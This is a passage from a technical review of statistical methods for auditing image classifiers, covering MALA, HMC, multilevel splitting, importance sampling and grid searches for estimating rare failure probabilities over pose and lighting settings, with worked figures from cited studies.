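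Suppose the prior is flat and confidence falls from 0.90 at 70° to 0.80 at 75°, at a steady 0.02 per degree. The slope of log f is 0.02/0.10 = 0.2 at 70° and 0.02/0.20 = 0.1 at 75°. With ε = 12.5, the random part of the step has a standard deviation of 5°, as before, and the proposal from 70° is centred on 72.5°. If the chain proposes 75°, the density ratio is 2. The reverse move is less likely to be proposed than the forward move, and correcting for this reduces the ratio to 1.04, which is still high enough for the chain to accept the move.

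MALA can climb a slope faster than the random walk, which helps a chain reach a nearby failure region. It doesn't help the chain cross the gap over the car, because the confidence there is constant. The gradient is therefore zero, and MALA becomes the ordinary random walk.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses the gradient to make longer moves. It treats −log f as the height of a landscape and the current setting as a ball on it. At each step, it gives the ball a random push, calculates how it would roll without friction for a fixed time, and proposes the place where it ends up. An acceptance test corrects for errors in the calculated path. The ball can travel far and still end up where the density is high, so HMC suits problems with many dimensions. *Does Hamiltonian Monte Carlo mix faster than a random walk* (Mangoubi, Pillai and Smith, 2018) cites results that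 HMC's running time often grows with d^0.25, where d is the number of dimensions, while the random walk's grows with d.

In HMC, the ball can leave a valley only if its push has enough energy. In the car example, the wall around each failure region has a height of ln 9,000, or about 9.1. Even if the wall's edges were smooth enough for HMC's calculation, only about one push in 50,000 would be strong enough. The random walk with 5° steps gets out about as rarely, once in about 45,000 steps. HMC does better after escaping, because the ball keeps rolling and may cross the whole gap.

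Mangoubi and colleagues proved a general version of this for a target with two equal normal peaks, at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation σ. As σ shrinks, the convergence rates of HMC and the random walk both fall in proportion to e^(−1/(2σ²)). By that formula, narrowing the peaks from 0.3 to 0.2 slows both samplers about a thousandfold. Longer HMC trajectories can't fix this, because the gradient at one peak contains no information about the other. A random walk with well-chosen long steps can do much better, as the 60° steps did, but choosing them requires knowing roughly where the peaks are.

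They expect an exception where a region is long and thin, because HMC can travel along it quickly while a random walk spends most of its time exploring it. Their proof covers an idealised HMC whose paths are calculated exactly. It doesn't cover the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a popular version that sets the rolling time automatically, though they expect similar results for it.

### Where the gradient comes from

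Both methods need the slope of the classifier's output with respect to the camera angle, the light and every other factor in θ. The chain rule gives this slope by multiplying the change in confidence per change in each pixel by the change in that pixel per change in θ, then summing over the pixels. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, gives the first factor. The second has to come from the renderer, and standard renderers can't compute it. In their search for misleading poses, Alcorn and colleagues therefore tried a renderer built to compute gradients, and also estimated slopes with an ordinary renderer by changing each pose number slightly and rendering again. With six pose numbers, this estimate takes at least six extra renders per gradient.

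Occlusion is a problem for both routes. When the camera moves and a tree starts to cover a headlight, a pixel changes abruptly from headlight to tree. The slope of its colour is zero before and after the change and undefined at the change, so a simple gradient calculation leaves out the effect of the moving edge. Fawzi and Frossard's black rectangles are an extreme case. If the program rounds their corners to whole pixels, a tiny movement changes nothing and the gradient is zero everywhere. Blurring edges can restore a useful slope, but the chain is then searching slightly different pictures.

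When the background is chosen from a list, it has no gradient, but the chain can still use gradient steps for the camera and light and ordinary random proposals for the background. Dawson and Fan (2023) suggested this combination in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* but tested only continuous factors.

Softmax values cause a different difficulty when they are very close to 0 or 1. At a confidence of 0.999999, a change in the raw scores hardly changes the confidence, so its gradient almost vanishes. But the sampler needs the gradient of log(1 − confidence), which doesn't vanish:

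log(1 − confidence) = log(sum of exp(z_k) over the wrong classes) − log(sum of exp(z_k) over all classes)

With two classes, the slope of the logarithm of one minus the confidence is almost equal, at high confidence, to the slope of the difference between the two raw scores. To benefit from this, the program must compute the logarithm from the raw scores. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a confidence above about 0.99999997 rounds to exactly 1, so computing the logarithm from the confidence gives minus infinity.

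The targets of Booth and colleagues don't have this advantage, because they use the softmax value itself. Suppose the search is for pictures that the classifier confidently classifies as a van, with σ = 0.05, and the current confidence in "van" is one in a million. The slope of the log target is then about 2,500 times smaller than with the error weight, so a gradient sampler gets little guidance until it is close to a picture that the classifier classifies as a van.

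### Results from robots and controllers

Most of the evidence on gradient-based searches for failures concerns robots and control systems, not image classifiers. Dawson and Fan alternated between searching for conditions that make a system fail and adjusting its design. Their systems included groups of robots, power grids and an automatic system that keeps a fighter jet from hitting the ground, and the conditions had between 5 and 1,280 dimensions. They sampled conditions with probability proportional to the prior multiplied by e^J, where J measures how bad the outcome is. They compared MALA with a random walk and with two optimisation methods, one that trained against random conditions and one that used gradient descent to find harmful ones.

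They then tested each final design under 100,000 random conditions. For the drone formation and the power grid, both kinds of optimisation wrongly indicated that the design had no failures left. Both kinds of chain predicted the worst cases accurately. The advantage came from sampling, because the random walk uses no gradients and had it too.

The evidence for gradients is weaker. MALA improved the designs in fewer rounds on most tasks, especially the larger ones. Dawson and Fan report that using gradients cut the number of iterations by up to half but typically made each run two to three times longer, so the saving in time could be small or nonexistent. They measured progress by the best design's performance, which doesn't show whether the chains reached every failure region. They included tempering but found that none of their problems needed it.

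Dawson and colleagues extended the method to robots that rely on cameras, which brings it closer to image classification. A convolutional network steered a simulated car on a highway and at an intersection, and another flew a drone among obstacles. In further tasks, a network found where to grasp a box or a mug in a depth image. The researchers wrote their own renderer, because no ready-made environment combined differentiable physics and rendering. The cost of gradients varied widely:

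| Task | Numbers in θ | One run without gradients | One run with gradients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20 | 0.70 s | 1.72 s | 2.5 |
| Intersection | 30 | 2.22 s | 6.65 s | 3.0 |
| Drone, fixed obstacles | 12 | 0.39 s | 1.77 s | 4.5 |
| Grasping | 4 | 0.0045 s | 0.0049 s | 1.1 |

On tasks without cameras, methods that used gradients generally led to lower failure rates after repair. On the camera tasks, ordinary gradient search did no better than a search without gradients. The researchers suspect that occlusions made the gradients unreliable. Their MALA version still did well on these tasks, and better than their random walk on some. They credit the acceptance test, which rejects large steps caused by bad gradients. However, only the MALA version switched to plain gradient descent in its last rounds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients on sampling.

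They also transferred the highway controller to a one-tenth-scale car. In simulation, repair reduced the failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% over 1,000 random conditions. On the real car, failures fell from five to one over 20 conditions (25% to 5%). If the two controllers were equally good, the repaired one would do at least this much better about 9% of the time.

### A smoother edge and a measure of coverage

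Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, wanted samples only from real failures. Like the target for an exact confidence, this gives a chain no guidance elsewhere, so they replaced the sharp edge with

f(x) = p(x) · exp(−Δ(x)² / (2ε))

where x is a sequence of disturbances, Δ is the distance to failure, and ε is a small variance, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. For failures, Δ is zero. For an image classifier, Δ could be the amount by which the correct class's raw score exceeds the highest wrong score. This would remove the dilution caused by small doubts, but a small ε would also build a very high wall between separate failure regions.

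They ran NUTS with 10 to 30 chains of 1,000 samples each and compared it with independent draws and with Particle Gibbs, an MCMC method that doesn't use gradients. To measure coverage, they laid a grid of n points over the space of disturbances and computed

C = 1 − (1/n) · Σ min(d_j, g)/g

where d_j is the distance from grid point j to the nearest sampled failure and g is the grid spacing. C is 1 if there is a failure at every grid point and 0 if there is none within one spacing of any point.

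| System | Measure | NUTS | Particle Gibbs | Independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | Share of failures | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| | Coverage | 0.75 | 0.0002 | 0.024 |
| Car and pedestrian | Share of failures | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| | Coverage | 0.020 | 0.00001 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Lunar lander | Share of failures | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |
| | Coverage | 0.21 | 0.003 | 0.00002 |

Coverage depends partly on how many failures a method finds. For the pendulum, NUTS had about 9,800 failures to place on the grid and Particle Gibbs had two. The driving test is more informative, because NUTS found less than five times as many failures as Particle Gibbs but had 2,000 times its coverage. Particle Gibbs found only collisions caused by sensor errors, while NUTS also found pedestrians who changed course. Coverage can't show how much is missing, since nobody knows what value a complete set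 of failures would have. The paper's figures for failures found per second don't agree with its failure rates and running times, so the gain in speed is uncertain.

Gradients alone didn't solve the problem of separate failure regions, so Delecki and colleagues used many chains. For the lander, which had several isolated kinds of failure, they first ran a gradient-free optimiser to choose a starting point for each chain.

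### Does the convergence guarantee apply to classifiers?

Dawson and Fan give a theorem that the number of MALA steps needed grows only with the square of the number of dimensions. It has three assumptions:

- The slope of the cost J changes by at most L per unit of distance.
- Outside a ball of radius R, the logarithm of the prior curves downwards at a rate of at least m.
- m is greater than L.

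For Fawzi and Frossard's target, J is log(1 − confidence). Many image networks break the first assumption because their ReLU units replace negative values with zero, which produces sudden changes of slope. Occlusion edges also break it. A uniform prior over a limited range doesn't meet the second assumption unless its ends are smoothed.

The third assumption is the most restrictive. For a normal prior with a standard deviation of 30°, m is 1/900, or about 0.0011. If confidence falls smoothly from 0.99 to 0.10 over 10° and is flat on both sides of that range, log(1 − confidence) rises by 4.5, so L is at least 0.18, about 160 times larger than the assumption allows.

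The logarithm of a normal prior curves downwards everywhere. If m is greater than L, the logarithm of the target does too, so it can have only one peak. With a normal prior, the theorem therefore doesn't cover separate failure regions. Other priors allow several peaks inside the ball, but the full bound in the paper's appendix contains the factor e^(40LR²). With L = 0.18 and R = 90°, the exponent is over 58,000. That makes the bound too large to be useful for an audit, though MALA may work much better than it suggests.

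### What is known about image classifiers

Gradients can guide a search over camera angles for views that mislead an image classifier. *RenderBender* (2024), a survey of attacks that use differentiable rendering, describes one such attack, ViewFool, which learned a neural 3D model of each object from 100 pictures and used it to find misleading viewpoints. ResNet-50 was less robust to these viewpoints than ViT-B/16, a newer type of network. However, such attacks don't compare samplers.

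No study published up to 2026 seems to compare random-walk and gradient-based chains on an image classifier's nuisance settings. Booth and colleagues came closest, but they never used HMC and a random walk on the same problem. A direct test could use a rendered object with several failure regions already mapped on a fine grid, run each sampler for the same computing time, and count how many regions each one reaches.

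## How are very rare failures found and their probability estimated?

The failures that a Markov chain finds are not enough to estimate how often a classifier fails. The chain could produce the same thousand pictures of a car mislabelled at dusk whether the classifier fails on a tenth of all journeys or on a billionth of them.

Let P be the probability that the classifier gives the wrong label when θ is drawn from the prior, which is the total prior probability of its failure regions. P differs from 1 − μ, which also includes the small probabilities that the classifier assigns to wrong labels when its answer is correct. For the car that the classifier mislabels only beyond 112°, P is 0.0001, but 1 − μ is about 0.01.

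The simplest way to estimate P is to draw N settings from the prior and count the wrong labels. The standard error, as a share of P, is then

√((1 − P) / (N·P))

so an error of 10% takes about 100/P draws. For P = 10⁻⁶ that is 100 million. At 3.75 seconds per picture, the speed of the CLEVR renderer that Booth and colleagues used, the draws would take almost 12 years on one machine.

Showing only that P is small takes fewer draws than estimating it, but still many. If n draws contain no failure, the auditor can be 95% confident that P is below about 3/n, so ruling out a P above 10⁻⁶ takes about three million draws. The 738 draws that estimate μ to within 0.05 could show only that P is below about 0.4%.

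### Splitting, level by level

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of fairly common ones. Kahn and Harris published the idea in 1951 to estimate particle transmission, and in 2001 the engineers Au and Beck introduced a close relative, subset simulation, for structural failures. Both methods need a score s(θ) that measures how close a setting is to failure. For a classifier, this can be the highest raw score of any wrong class minus the raw score of the correct class, so that s ≥ 0 means a wrong label. With rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero,

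P = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1})

In the adaptive version, the program chooses the thresholds as it goes. With 10,000 settings it works as follows.

1. Draw 10,000 settings from the prior, run the classifier on each and compute the scores.
2. Take the 1,000th highest score as the threshold L, or zero if that score is above zero.
3. Multiply the estimate of P, which starts at 1, by the share of settings that reach L. This is normally one tenth.
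4. Keep only those settings and draw 10,000 copies from them at random.
5. Move each copy by M Metropolis steps that target the prior restricted to s ≥ L. The chain rejects every proposal that scores below L.
6. Go back to step 2, unless the threshold was zero.

Without the moves in step 5, the program would keep sorting copies of the same settings, and after four levels only one of the original 10,000 settings would be left. The moves replace the copies with new settings that are just as close to failure.

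If P = 10⁻⁶, the program needs six levels. The thresholds here are invented:

| Level | Threshold | Share that reaches it | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9.2 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | −6.9 | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | −4.8 | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | −3.0 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | −1.4 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The original 10,000 draws had only a 1% chance of containing a failure, but a thousand of the settings at the sixth level are failures. If P were 3 × 10⁻⁶, the share of failures at that level would be 0.3.

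If the settings at each level were independent, the relative standard error after K levels would be about √(9K/N), or 7.3% in this example.

### Tests on neural networks

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) applied adaptive splitting to neural networks. They first tested a small network that takes six numbers and predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification showed that 172 of the 500 properties the network should satisfy could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and none for the other 328. Independent sampling missed eight of the 172, even with 10¹⁰ draws per property. That many draws would miss an event with a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ only 5% of the time, so most of the eight are probably rarer than that.

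A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, while independent sampling took about 3 minutes. Webb and colleagues describe the gain as several orders of magnitude for properties whose violations aren't rare, but these times differ by a factor of 60. The comparison also favours splitting, because the independent runs always used ten billion draws. For a property violated 1% of the time, 10,000 draws would have been enough for a relative error of about 10%.

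When no failure exists, the thresholds rise but never reach zero, so Webb and colleagues stop the program once its estimate of the failure probability falls below a chosen limit. Reaching the limit doesn't prove that there are no failures. In one experiment they set the limit at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

No prior is accurate enough to give such a small probability a practical meaning. Even at one in a million, the estimate depends heavily on the tail of the prior. Suppose a classifier fails only when the camera is more than 143° to one side, and the azimuth has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 30°. The failure probability is then about 10⁻⁶. Raising the standard deviation to 33° makes it almost eight times larger.

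The image tests used random noise, with every pixel changed by an independent amount up to a limit ε:

| Images | Network | Settings (N) | Most moves per level (M) | Independent draws for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two hidden layers of 256 units | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 billion |
| CIFAR-10 | Two hidden layers of 256 units | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 billion |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, about 2 million parameters | 300 | 2,000 | 5 million |

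CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. On all three collections, the estimates from splitting agreed with those from independent sampling wherever failures were common enough for independent sampling to find them. For MNIST, 250 moves per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 pictures have about four times as many inputs as MNIST pictures and needed more moves. On the small networks, a splitting run took a few minutes, compared with about 20 minutes for independent sampling. On the DenseNet, it took 5 to 15 minutes, compared with about an hour.

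For rarer failures, the only check was that the estimates stabilized as M increased. The graphs also use a logarithmic scale, which makes large errors look small. With 300 settings and P = 10⁻⁶, the formula above gives a relative standard error of 42%. That is accurate enough to tell 10⁻⁶ from 10⁻⁸, but not to rank two similar classifiers.

Webb and colleagues also used the estimates to track a network's failure probability during training. They trained an MNIST network to resist pixel changes of up to 0.1 and tested it on 50 images. The failure probability fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. A test that only checks whether any failure exists could have missed this.

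### What can go wrong with the estimate

Splitting gives the right answer on average if step 5 produces perfect samples and the scores vary continuously. In practice, M is finite and the copies stay correlated with the settings they came from. Webb and colleagues found that more moves always helped. Varying the number of settings between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference, but varying the share kept at each level did. Keeping half the settings instead of a tenth reduces the variance in theory, but it introduced bias, particularly when there were few moves. It also needs about 20 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁶.

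Scores that don't vary continuously can make the program repeat the same level forever. If the score is the same everywhere outside a tiny failure region, all 10,000 settings tie, so they all reach the threshold and the share is always 1. Raw scores are safer than softmax values because they still vary where the confidence rounds to 1. Ties can also come from choosing backgrounds from a list, or from rounding the corner coordinates of black rectangles to whole pixels.

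Splitting can also give an inaccurate estimate when there are separate failure regions. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, warn that the chains can become trapped in one part of the space. Suppose a classifier fails on very dark scenes, which have a prior probability of 10⁻⁶, and its scores worsen steadily as the light fades. It also fails on a narrow range of overhead views with a prior probability of 10⁻⁵, but its scores don't worsen just outside that range. The chains could then move towards the dark scenes and miss the overhead views, which are more likely.

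About nine runs in ten start with no overhead failures among their 10,000 draws. Their settings then gather in the dark scenes, short moves can't reach the overhead views, and the estimate is 10⁻⁶, 11 times too low. In the tenth run, the initial draws happen to include one overhead failure. It and its copies survive every level, and the estimate is about 10⁻⁴, nine times too high. The average over many runs is right, but an auditor who made five runs would probably get similar estimates, all far too low. Kanjilal and Bect propose choosing the intermediate levels so that settings survive in several directions.

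### Replacing pixel noise with nuisance factors

Splitting needs only a distribution to draw from, a score and a way to move between samples, so it isn't limited to pixel noise. An auditor can draw θ from a prior over poses and lights, apply it to the image x and compute the score of the transformed image T_θ x. The chains then move through nine or twelve numbers instead of thousands of pixels.

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, describe a convenient way to change the prior. The chain moves through standard normal numbers g, and a formula turns them into settings. For a light whose power is uniform between 0.1 and 1, the formula would be 0.1 + 0.9·Φ(g), where Φ(g) is the probability that a standard normal number is below g. The proposal is

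g′ = (g + b·n) / √(1 + b²)

where n is a new standard normal number and b sets the step size. If g follows the standard normal distribution, so does g′, and moves in the two directions balance. The chain can therefore accept every proposal that scores above the threshold, without computing a ratio of densities.

Running time is a bigger obstacle. With 10,000 settings and 1,000 moves each, splitting runs the classifier ten million times per level. That took seconds for the collision network, but at 3.75 seconds per rendered picture, one machine would need more than a year per level, or about seven years for the six levels needed to reach P = 10⁻⁶. The 10,000 chains can run in parallel, but the moves within each chain must run in sequence, and so must the levels. Even with 10,000 machines, the six levels would take over six hours.

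With so many moves, splitting isn't always cheaper than independent draws. The table assumes that the moves work perfectly:

| P | Relative standard error | Classifier runs with splitting | Independent draws for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.2% | 30 million | 370,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 7.3% | 60 million | 185 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 9.0% | 90 million | 123 billion |

When the failure probability is one in a thousand, independent draws take about 80 times less computation than splitting. At one in a million, splitting reduces computation by only a factor of three, and its advantage becomes large at still smaller probabilities. A nuisance space with few dimensions may need far fewer than 1,000 moves, which would favor splitting. Webb and colleagues suggest that gradients might reduce the number further, and *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) proposes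 an estimator that uses them.

Tit and colleagues reduce the computation by testing only whether P is below a chosen limit. Their program keeps as few as two settings. At each step it discards the one farther from failure and replaces it with a copy of the other, then moves the copy about 50 times while keeping its score above that of the discarded setting. If both settings become failures too soon, the classifier doesn't pass. For a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ and a 1% risk of passing a classifier that exceeds it, the program needs at most 64 steps, or about 3,200 runs of the classifier. At 3.75 seconds each, these take a little over three hours. Tit and colleagues estimate that their method needs about 10,000 times less computation than that of Webb and colleagues, but the factor is closer to 4,000 because each of their steps lowers the probability by less than a splitting level does.

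However, the test often rejects safe classifiers. By the paper's formula, a classifier with P = 10⁻¹², a hundredth of the limit, would pass only about 13% of the time. Using 20 settings would raise this to 96% but take eight times as much computation. The 1% guarantee also assumes that each moved copy is independent of its original. With only two settings, both can easily stay in the same part of the nuisance space and miss a failure region elsewhere.

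### Learned scores

Subset simulation normally uses a hand-designed score, but *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned one. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each altered image into a list of numbers, to place failures and correct classifications in different areas. A "ruler" measures how close an image is to the failures. One ruler uses the image's position along a line from the centre of the correct group to the centre of the failures, and another uses its distance to the failures relative to their spread.

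They tested this on MNIST digits with altered inputs, using a million random alterations per image as the reference. After trying 13 rulers on 50 images, they took the best five and compared them with ordinary subset simulation on 100 new images:

| Method | Average estimate of P | Mean absolute error | Classifier runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.00403 | – | 1,000,000 |
| Best ruler | 0.00403 | 0.0000114 | 667,040 |
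| Ordinary subset simulation | 0.00964 | 0.00572 | 447,160 |

The best ruler's error was about 500 times smaller. But Wang and colleagues attribute the ordinary method's failure to a miscalibrated threshold, which they took from earlier work along with its other settings. The result therefore shows how harmful a bad threshold can be, but it is little evidence about hand-made scores in general. Webb and colleagues used the difference between raw scores, which needs no calibration because it is above zero whenever the label is wrong. A learned ruler has no such exact boundary, so its estimate is right only if the chosen cut-off matches the real failures.

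The failures in this test weren't rare either. At a probability of 0.4%, about 25,000 independent draws would give a relative error of 10%, and 667,000 would give 2%. Training the encoder also requires examples of failures. A million draws contained plenty here, but if the failure probability were 10⁻⁶, they would contain one on average. The method is more promising where no natural score exists.

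Wang and colleagues also prove a bound that holds at whichever level the program stops. With probability at least 1 − δ,

estimate ≤ (true probability) / δ

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. The bound doesn't limit how far the estimate can fall below the true probability, which usually matters more for safety. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ would rule out a true probability below 5 × 10⁻⁸ but not one of 10⁻³. The inequality therefore gives only a lower limit on the true probability, although the paper's appendix describes the reported probability as a valid upper bound.

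The proof assumes that, given what happened at earlier levels, the expected estimate of each share is no larger than the true share. When the program sets its thresholds so that one tenth of the sample survives, this assumption requires the true share to be at least one tenth every time. Even with perfect sampling, the true share would be slightly below one tenth about half of the time. With 20,000 settings per level, the shortfall is typically around 2%, which is small compared with a factor of 20. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theory doesn't guarantee the direction of this error, and they rely on their experiments to support the assumption.

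### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws settings from a different distribution, q(θ), that produces more failures, and then corrects for the difference:

P ≈ (1/N) · Σ f(θᵢ) · p(θᵢ)/q(θᵢ), with each θᵢ drawn from q

Here f is 1 for a wrong label and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an auditor suspects that failures lie in a range of settings that holds 10⁻⁴ of the prior probability. Suppose also that all the failures are in this range and that their total probability P is 10⁻⁶. The auditor takes half of the draws from this range and half from the whole prior. About one draw in 200 is then a failure, and each failure gets a weight of about 0.0002, which gives an estimate of 0.005 × 0.0002 = 10⁻⁶. Estimating P with an error of 10% takes about 20,000 draws this way, compared with 100 million from the prior alone.

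A bad choice of q can make the estimate very inaccurate. If q never reaches some failure region, the sum leaves that region out. If q reaches it only rarely, a single draw from there can have a very large weight. The variance can even be infinite, as Lipkis and Agogino note in *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025). Taking some draws from the prior prevents this by limiting the weights, which cannot exceed 2 in the example.

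The ideal q is the prior restricted to failures, which is exactly what a chain confined to failures samples. But every weight would then equal P, the number the auditor is trying to find. Lipkis and Agogino avoid this with path sampling, which runs chains on a series of distributions between the prior and the failures and adds up the changes. The same idea works for the tempered targets p(θ) · (1 − confidence)^t:

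ln(1 − μ) = ∫₀¹ E_t[ln(1 − confidence)] dt

where E_t is the average over the chain at t. An auditor who already runs tempered chains can therefore estimate 1 − μ from their records. Finding P requires a path that ends at the wrong labels alone. In their experiments, Lipkis and Agogino saw a small upward bias in the logarithm of P, which shrank as the number of samples grew.

Webb and colleagues rejected using importance sampling on pixel noise because the method works badly in many dimensions. That objection is weaker when there are only a few nuisance factors.

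### Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method learns q from the failures it finds. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) used it on school arithmetic problems whose names and numbers a program can swap. Each problem template had about 100,000 versions. The distribution q started uniform. In each of ten rounds, they drew versions from q and counted how often each name or number occurred in the versions answered wrongly, weighting each of these versions by p/q. They then shifted q a tenth of the way towards these frequencies. At the end they mixed q with the original uniform distribution and estimated P by importance sampling.

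This works when a few values cause most of the failures. In one template, about 82% of the errors by the language model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite often failed when it had to multiply 35 by 43, and uniform sampling needed 156 times as many answers as the method to reach the same precision. Many other savings were only between one- and fivefold, and the method saved almost nothing on one template with more widespread errors.

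The version they used has two limitations for image audits. It treats the factors as independent, so if a classifier fails from above at dusk and at eye level at noon, q will also give high probability to the two safe combinations. It also can't start learning until it has drawn a failure. This was not a problem at error rates of roughly 0.01% to 0.1%, for which they report precise results, but it would be at 10⁻⁶. Other versions start with the settings closest to failure and raise the threshold in stages, as splitting does, but they need a score that measures how close each setting is to failure.

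Researchers now apply subset simulation to language models too. Wang and colleagues use it to study forbidden answers, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study extremely long or repetitive ones.

### When every picture is expensive

If a simulator is slow, an auditor can fit a fast statistical model to a small number of results and use it to predict the rest. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) did this for a neural network that finds runways in camera images. A flight simulator generated the images from two nuisance factors, the approach angle and the distance to the runway. The prior for the angle was normal with mean 3° and standard deviation 0.5°, and the prior for the distance gave more probability to shorter distances.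 A failure was a runway that the network didn't detect.

Their statistical model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at an untested setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Each round tests three new settings: one where the model is most uncertain, one on the predicted edge of a failure region, and one inside a predicted failure region. The choice also favours settings that are likely under the prior, though this preference fades over the rounds for the first two. To estimate the failure probability at the end, the program divides the two ranges into a 500-by-500 grid and adds up the prior probability of every point where the model predicts a failure. This takes 250,000 predictions but no further pictures.

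The method reportedly gave more accurate estimates with orders of magnitude fewer runs than sampling methods, and it was already supplementing the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. But its estimate includes only the failures that its model predicts. If none of the tested settings falls in or near a small failure region, the model will probably predict correct answers there, and the estimate will be too low.

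## When is MCMC a better choice than a grid, an optimiser or an image generator?

With one or two nuisance factors, an auditor can often test settings at regular intervals and needs no search. For example, the classifier gets the parked car wrong from above (80° to 100°) and from behind (160° to 180°). A grid with one view every 10° has 19 points, six of them in these failure regions. The random walk with 5° steps needed about a million steps to get from one region to the other.

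### When a grid is enough

A grid gives a map of where the classifier fails. It can't get stuck, its points can run in parallel, and an auditor who weights them by the prior can estimate both μ and the failure probability P from the same pictures. But each new factor multiplies the number of pictures to render. The table assumes steps of 10° and the CLEVR renderer's 3.75 seconds per picture. Elevation takes only 18 steps because it covers 180°.

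| Angles varied | Calculation | Pictures per object | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azimuth | 36 | 36 | 2 minutes |
| Azimuth and elevation | 36 × 18 | 648 | 41 minutes |
| All three pose angles | 36 × 18 × 36 | 23,328 | 1 day |
| Pose and two light angles | 23,328 × 36 × 18 | 15,116,544 | 1.8 years |

A grid can also miss failure regions that lie between its points. If a region is 5° wide in each of three angles and its position is random, a 10° grid has a point inside it one time in eight. With five angles, the chance is one in 32. Halving the step to 5° would catch the region, but would take eight times as many pictures with three angles and 32 times as many with five.

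One way to limit the computation is to vary only a few factors together. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) uses separate sets of images for pose, scale, camera rotation, viewing height and occlusion, each with 92 object models under 27 lighting environments. These sets can reveal failures that require a certain pose and certain lighting, but not failures that require a certain pose and an occluding object.

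Even a list of backgrounds can make a grid take a lot of computation. In their 3DB experiments, Leclerc and colleagues placed objects from 16 classes in only 20 of their 408 environments, to save computation, and tested all 408 with a single coffee mug. The classifier did best on the mug in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities. They think this is because the outdoor backgrounds were less cluttered. However, ResNet-18 recognised their mug only 13.4% of the time in an easy pose on plain white, compared with 42% for ImageNet photographs of mugs, so the 3D model may have caused many of the errors.

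3DB lets users choose the objects, the changes and the search policy for selecting which scenes to render, so they aren't limited to a grid and could in principle run a Markov chain in the same tool.

*Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examined where a small turn of the camera changes a network's features, the numbers it computes from an image before any classification. A grid was the right choice for this question. The study used 72 views of each of 8,200 household objects, one every 5° around the object, or 590,400 pictures in all. The same number of pictures would cover only 25 objects on the three-angle grid above.

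For each view, they measured the average difference between its features and those of neighbouring views, and called the 3% of views with the largest differences unstable. A grid suits this measure because every view has neighbours at a known distance. They sorted the unstable views into accidental ones, which hide an object's shape, and unusual ones. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, had the right category among its top five predictions for 69% of stable views, 43% of unusual views and 3% of accidental views.

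The accidental views shouldn't all count as failures, because a person might not recognise a painting seen exactly from the side either, when only its edge shows. The unusual views are more informative, and they differed greatly between the nine networks. On average, only 12% of the views that were unusual for at least one network in a pair were unusual for both, so an auditor would have to repeat the test for each network. Elevation and lighting varied at random in these pictures, so the grid doesn't map their effects systematically.

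### The worst failure, the nearest failure or a fair sample

An optimiser moves towards the best value of some score, such as the lowest true-class confidence or the smallest change that causes an error. It may need far fewer pictures than a grid, but it returns a different kind of answer from a sampler. Suppose a classifier has two failure regions:

| Region | Share of prior | Confidence in the correct label | Turn from the front view | Share of sampled failures |
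|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.10 | 40° | 99% |
| B | 0.01% | 0.02 | 15° | 1% |

A perfect search for either the lowest confidence or the smallest turn ends in B. A sampler that follows Fawzi and Frossard's target draws almost all its failures from A, which is a hundred times more likely under the prior. An auditor deciding what to fix first needs to know about A, though an attacker would be more interested in B.

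Running the optimiser many times from random starts can find both regions, but, as with chains, the share of runs that end in a region doesn't measure that region's probability.

### Searches over pose and lighting

Alcorn and colleagues compared three search methods on Inception-v3. For each of 30 objects, they took 50 wrong labels and made 50 attempts per label to find a pose that the classifier would give that label.

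| Search | Attempts that reached the chosen label | Highest confidence reached in that label |
|---|---|---|
| Random poses | 78% | 0.29 |
| Gradients estimated from extra renders | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

The figures are medians. Alcorn and colleagues warn that the results in the last row aren't directly comparable with the others. The renderer used for that row also produced poorer pictures, and they describe its gradients as surprisingly noisy.

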